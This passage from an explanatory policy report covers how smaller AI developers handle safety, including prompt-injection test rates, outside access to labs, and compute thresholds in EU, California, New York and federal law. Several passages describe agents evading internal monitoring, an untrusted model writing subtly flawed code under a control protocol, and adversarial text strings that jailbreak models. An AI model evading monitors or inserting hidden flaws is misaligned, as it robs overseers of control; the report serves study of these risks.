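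The sample of 20 models, four of them open-weight, is too small to separate the effects of size, openness, age and country. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers. It says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Nvidia's model did poorly even though Nvidia worked with Gray Swan on new tests.

The ranking changes when Gray Swan tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The Ukrainian news report InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds:

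| Model | At least one success in 15 attacks | Implied chance per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 7% |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | 17% |

The last column assumes that each attack has the same, independent chance of success. Google's newest models did best here, just ahead of Anthropic's, and open-weight models again did much worse. Someone who downloads and runs a model has to add their own defences against such attacks. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, argues that a company doing this needs to know whether the model behaves reasonably by default.

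### Who receives outside assessment

The leading developers get far more attention from outside assessors. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR's first joint assessment of the risk that AI agents might escape human control covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In the institute's survey, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and the British and American government institutes among its testers. It gave testers a version of the model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It also admitted that its own staff were already using the model widely before the testers finished.

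Some assessors now work inside AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own scope. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their findings and ask them to delay publication.

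Close access can reveal problems that never appear in public documents. Before those agreements, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models.

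No smaller developer is known to have a similar arrangement. Assessors have few staff, so it makes sense for them to start with the companies with the most capable models. But if 20 developers eventually build models that need this kind of scrutiny, six people at each would mean 120 specialists, and cheaper compute doesn't increase the number of specialists available.

Once Z.ai or Moonshot publishes an open-weight model, anyone can test it thoroughly without permission, including hostile governments and rival companies. But by then the developer can no longer withdraw the weights. Testers also learn nothing about how the company monitors its own agents or protects models it hasn't released.

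Knowledge about safety failures is therefore lopsided. Researchers know about a gap in OpenAI's internal monitoring because OpenAI let them look for it. DeepSeek could have the same gap, or no internal monitoring at all, and nobody outside the company would know.

### What small organisations have contributed

Organisations with little compute have produced some of the most useful safety research, often by studying other people's models. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, a non-profit, developed ways to use a capable model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. They treated GPT-4 as the untrusted model and had it write programs, some with hidden flaws. GPT-3.5, a weaker model that they trusted, looked for suspicious programs, and people checked a small number of them. The experiments needed no large training run, and leading companies have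 since started researching control too.

University researchers have exposed weaknesses that leading developers had missed. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues searched for strings of odd-looking text that made small open-weight models comply with harmful requests. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Zou and his co-author Kolter, both of Carnegie Mellon University, later helped found Gray Swan, a company that now tests leading developers' models.

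EleutherAI built the Pythia models, mainly for research, before it filtered dangerous biology out of training data for *Deep Ignorance*. The 16 models, released in 2023, have 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained them on the same text in the same order and published 154 saved copies of each from different points in training. Researchers can use these copies to find out when a model develops a behaviour or memorises a passage. The Allen Institute for AI does something similar with its larger Olmo models by publishing the training data along with the weights. No leading developer offers outsiders comparable access to the training of its main models.

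Smaller companies that publish weights help safety researchers even if they do no alignment research themselves. The Future of Life Institute counts the open-weight models of Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral as giving outside researchers deep access, and notes that DeepSeek also releases copies of its models saved partway through training. None of the four is known to run a grant or mentoring programme for safety research.

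The three highest-rated companies fund outside safety research. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI set up for independent research. Google DeepMind has a fund that distributes $5–15 million a year, and Anthropic pays and supervises research fellows for four months. Small safety organisations thus depend partly on the leading companies for money and on smaller developers for models to study. If the strongest open-weight developers closed their models, researchers outside the leading companies would lose much of their access to capable systems, even if the cost of compute kept falling.

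## Laws and shared resources that shape smaller developers' safety work

The main AI safety laws in Europe and the United States use training compute to decide which developers have the strictest duties. Most smaller developers fall below the thresholds. As training methods improve, models as capable as those the laws cover today will also fall below the thresholds. Public computing, research grants and free tests can make safety work cheaper for small teams, but using them is voluntary.

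### Duties under the current laws

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission could fine them from August 2026.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers that also had over $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to it in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier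 AI Developers* (2026). The New York duties below come from the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Document the model, respect copyright, summarise the training data |
| EU AI Act | The same, above 10^25 FLOP | Also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model |
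| SB 53 | Developers of a model above 10^26 FLOP | Publish basic facts about each such model, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| SB 53 | The same, with over $500 million in revenue | Also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments, report every three months on risks from internal use |
| RAISE Act | Same two levels as SB 53 | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours; large developers also register and share the regulator's costs |

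The New York law's fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that crosses 10^26 FLOP faces little risk under it. The law also exempts academic research at New York universities.

EU rules ease the burden on small developers in several ways. Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who publishes a model under a free and open-source licence can skip much of the documentation, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Act also calls for simpler ways for small firms to comply. According to guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a team that adapts someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if its additional training uses more than a third of the original compute. The SEA-LION project used a little over 1%, which would be far below that threshold.

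California's lawmakers removed smaller companies from SB 53 as the bill moved through the legislature. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they responded to opponents' concerns by raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropping independent audits, and excluding models below the compute threshold. They also took away the state attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

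### How better methods undermine a fixed threshold

Suppose an ability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today. If methods improve by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years it takes

10^26 ÷ g^t FLOP

| Yearly gain in methods | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Time until the ability needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
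| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |

Any improvement in training methods brings the compute needed for this ability below the American threshold. If that compute falls sixfold a year, the middle estimate, it will be well below the European threshold within two years. Renting H100s for the final training run would then cost about $4.6 million instead of $165 million, assuming March 2026 rental prices and chips running at 40% of their top speed. A start-up like Arcee could afford that if it knew the better methods.

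Cheaper chips bring more of the smaller developers under the law, because more of them can afford to train a model above 10^26 FLOP. Better methods have the opposite effect, because they let developers train equally capable models with less compute and stay below that threshold. The effect of better methods is probably stronger, since methods have been improving faster than chips and chip rents rose during most of 2026.

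Some strong models are already below the thresholds. DeepSeek-V3.2 is far more capable than the original GPT-4, but training it took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 was probably above that threshold. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it, from 12 developers. The European threshold therefore covers many older models that are less dangerous than some newer models it doesn't cover.

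The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP excludes some of the most advanced models. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less compute than that to train, and according to Kaplan some of them advanced the frontier. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover its "frontier models", which the law defines by compute, so the Claude models below the threshold appear to be exempt from this requirement. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway. But a company that kept every training run below 10^26 FLOP would have no duties under SB 53's compute-based rules, regardless of its revenue or its models' capabilities.

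Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, is another gap in the laws. California counts the compute a developer uses on its own model, but its definition has no provision for adding the compute used to build the stronger one. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the original RAISE Act covered distilled models if they cost more than $5 million in compute, but the amended definition has no such clause. Even the original would not have covered a small team that trains a model on a million answers for about $22,000.

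LawAI, a legal research institute that advised California to use compute thresholds alongside other measures, calls updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". It expects a law that isn't updated to stop covering its intended targets by default. The EU is better prepared than California to update its rules. The Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold itself, and it can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model is as capable as those above. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. In California, the Department of Technology has to recommend new definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

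### Federal bills that would replace state laws

Congress spent much of 2026 on proposals for a national law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte's June draft of the act would have barred states from "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. The draft defines development as whatever a developer does before deploying the model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also added a revenue test to the definition of a frontier developer, while the state laws apply such a test only at the higher level. A small company with a powerful model could therefore have escaped federal duties, and states could not have regulated how it trained the model.

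Obernolte's next bill, introduced in July with support from both parties, is more detailed. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three levels of duty, measuring money over the previous three years:

| Level | Test | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model above 10^26 FLOP | Report on each such model, report serious incidents |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, pay for a yearly independent audit |
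| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Pay a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety work continuously |

At its earlier rate of $216 million a year, Z.ai would spend $648 million on R&D compute over three years. It would count as large only if it also spent about $350 million on staff and other development costs and had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

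The bill requires a new Commerce Department official to review the thresholds at least every two years and to take better algorithms into account, but the official may only raise them. The bill's stated aim is to cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold because they reduce the compute needed for a given ability. A sixfold yearly gain would reduce it by a factor of 36 over two years. Allowing only increases would be sensible if the aim were to cover only the companies that spend the most.

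The bill's emergency powers have the same weakness, because they apply only to models above 10^26 FLOP. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office describes orders that could suspend work on a model, or its use, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one, with fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation. The government could use these orders to stop a leading developer from releasing a dangerous model, but not a follower that reached the same ability with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The bill would also stop states from adding their own rules on catastrophic-risk reporting, audits and incidents, and it names the California, New York and Illinois measures as targets. The Illinois bill, which the governor was expected to sign when DLA Piper wrote in June, was the only one of the three to require outside audits.

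Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft Senate bill from September that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considered it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei replied that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one California passed.

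No national law had replaced the state laws by mid-November. Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the president, who prefers light regulation, could veto any bill. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Other ways to decide which developers to cover

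Lawmakers could lower the compute threshold as methods improve. To keep covering an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, the threshold would have to fall to 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP after three years if methods became six times more efficient each year. Renting chips for a training run of that size would cost less than $800,000, so if compliance cost $1 million, it would cost more than the run. The Allen Institute would have to comply, because its Olmo 3.1 32B took more than twice that much compute. A team that used enough compute to pass the threshold would also have to comply, even if its methods were outdated and its model was weak.

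A better option for small firms is to base the duties on what a model can do. Most would only have to pay for testing. Eight runs of a broad set of agent benchmarks cost about $36,000 per model, or 1.3% of the cost of renting chips for Olmo's final training run. But tests for hacking or biological weapons also need specialists, and a developer that tests carelessly may miss one of its model's abilities. Developers also cannot test a model before training it, so they would not know in advance which rules applied. SB 53 directs California's reviewers to favour definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify. Compute meets both criteria, which is the strongest practical argument for basing the duties on it.

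The two approaches work well together. A low compute threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, could trigger only a short set of tests, and the full duties would apply only to models that show a dangerous ability. A small developer with a harmless model would have to pay only for the tests. Someone would still have to update the tests, and small models distilled from stronger ones could still fall below the threshold and avoid testing.

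The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered developers that spent over $5 million on compute for one frontier model and over $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). These spending tests exempt small firms almost completely, and a company cannot avoid the $100 million test by training many efficient models. But the $4.6 million run in the example above would fall just below the $5 million threshold. A revenue test misses well-funded start-ups that build a powerful model before they have sold anything. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act also use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales jump from $100 million to $2 billion in one year does not count as "large" until the next.

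A company's spending and revenue show what it can afford better than they show what its model can do. They are therefore a sensible way to decide which companies should pay for a yearly audit, but not which models need testing.

Governments could instead require cloud companies to check who their customers are and report unusually large training runs. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers in January 2024. A small developer would have to do very little beyond proving its identity, though cloud companies might pass on their own costs. Training runs are hard to recognise, however. Training with 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 1,000 H100s for 80 days, but a company could place the same order to run a chatbot. The cloud company may not be able to tell the difference without inspecting its customer's work. A developer can also split its training between providers or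 buy its own chips.

### For and against exempting smaller developers

California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, similarly argued that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Their main reason is that a fixed compliance cost takes a much larger share of a small budget. Rules that only large companies can afford to follow would also protect those companies from competition.

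Different rules in each state add to the burden. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues for a single federal law on the grounds that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing. This is a good argument for uniform rules, which would most benefit small firms with one lawyer, but it leaves open how strict those rules should be. The patchwork has also become less of a problem for frontier models since New York copied most of California's definitions. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments also cut New York's penalties to a tenth of their original level, bringing them closer to California's.

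The argument against exempting small companies is that a model's danger depends on its abilities, not on who trained it. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, and a small company's model could cause one as easily as a leading company's. A small company is also less able to pay for the damage. The legislature partly agreed, finding that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need another law.

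That future may arrive before legislators can act. The best open-weight models are four to eight months behind the leaders, while California's Department of Technology reports once a year and the legislature then needs time to respond. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could already turn security fixes into working attacks.

A register entry or a 50-page framework from a ten-person company would protect very few people, so exempting smaller developers from such paperwork is easy to defend. It is much harder to defend exempting them from testing once a model comes close to an ability that leading developers have found dangerous. Second-tier companies such as Z.ai and MiniMax could afford such tests.

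American and European laws also have limited power over the Chinese companies behind most of the strongest open-weight models. A state can fine a company that does business there, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. A Chinese company that never sells to Californians also has little reason to file reports with the state.

### Public computing and research grants

Governments can also make safety work cheaper. Most of the public money so far has gone to computing for researchers, as in the American pilot programme. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips about as fast as H100s. At 40% of top speed, the whole machine could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about eight weeks, but many projects share it. Its total capacity is about 0.3% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

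Public computing produced the Swiss model Apertus, whose developers trained it on a national supercomputer and published the weights and the training recipe. University groups could use machines of this size to study how pretraining choices affect safety.

California has made less progress. SB 53 creates a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and safer AI, but doesn't pay for any chips. The group's report is due by 1 January 2027. CalMatters' *SB 53* explains that the CalCompute part of the law takes effect only if the state provides the money, and that the group dissolves once it submits its report.

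A start-up that receives free public computing time may use all of it to build a better product unless the grant requires safety work. Governments could reserve a share of the time for safety research, or require anyone who trains a large model on a public machine to test the model before release.

Grants for safety research avoid that problem and can pay for people, whose salaries do not fall with the price of compute. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, grants of up to £1 million each and free cloud computing from Amazon. By February 2026, the fund had grown to about £27 million and chosen about 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each. That could pay two researchers for a couple of years. It is too early to judge the results. The money goes mainly to researchers, so it helps small developers only if they later use the findings.

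### Government testing and free tools

A government laboratory can test models for many developers with one team of specialists. CAISI already works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, enough to pay about 330 specialists $300,000 a year each. Much of the money would have to go to computing and secure facilities, but even half that many specialists would be more than enough to assign six to each of 20 developers.

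CAISI and UK AISI have tested models from the smaller developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, but mostly after release. Free testing before release would help small companies more than a chip subsidy would, because they lack specialists and secure systems. But the developer would have to trust a government with an unreleased model, and a Chinese company is unlikely to trust CAISI.

Free tools reach more developers. In 2024, UK AISI released Inspect, open-source software for writing and running tests, so small teams don't have to build their own. Sharing collections of test questions also avoids duplicated work. If 20 developers each made their own version of WMDP, they would spend over $4 million in total, while one shared version would cost a twentieth as much.

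The National Deep Inference Fabric helps university groups study models that need more memory than their own computers have. It runs large open-weight models on shared servers and lets researchers examine and change the models' internal calculations over the internet, so a student with a laptop can study a model that needs two eight-chip servers. David Bau's laboratory leads the project with a $9 million grant from the US National Science Foundation.

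Developers can train their models to pass shared tests if the questions are public, and publishing detailed questions about weapons could help an attacker. Governments therefore need to keep some tests private and run those themselves. Using a free tool still takes staff time, so some developers may not bother.

### Using the leaders' head start

If followers will eventually reach most dangerous abilities whatever the law requires of them, it makes sense to prepare. Heim and Pilz propose doing so in the "critical period" between a leader's discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to careless or hostile groups. Leaders would warn governments as soon as they found the ability, and governments would study how much harm it could do. Leaders could then build defences with their stronger models and run more copies of them than an attacker could, for example to search widely used software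 for flaws.

Followers are four to eight months behind, so a leader that spent two months on tests before warning anyone would leave only two to six months of the critical period for everything else. That may be enough to repair a program and send out the update, but it is not enough to develop a vaccine, since even the first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation. A leader that delays its own release gains some extra time, as long as followers depend on copying the released model.

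Heim and Pilz recognise that defence may fail in fields such as biotechnology, where attackers have a large advantage. In those fields, they want governments to act early and develop ways to delay the spread of dangerous abilities, including tighter control over who gets large amounts of compute. Such controls weaken as better methods reduce the compute an attacker needs, so they can only delay the spread, not prevent it.

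The state laws already provide part of the warning system. Large developers have to send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. From 2027, New York will receive similar reports and may pass them to other government bodies. But these duties cover only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The public learns even less, and later, through annual summaries of safety incidents. California's first is due in January 2027 and New York's in 2028. By the time a yearly summary reaches the people who have to prepare defences, a follower may already have published a model with the same ability.
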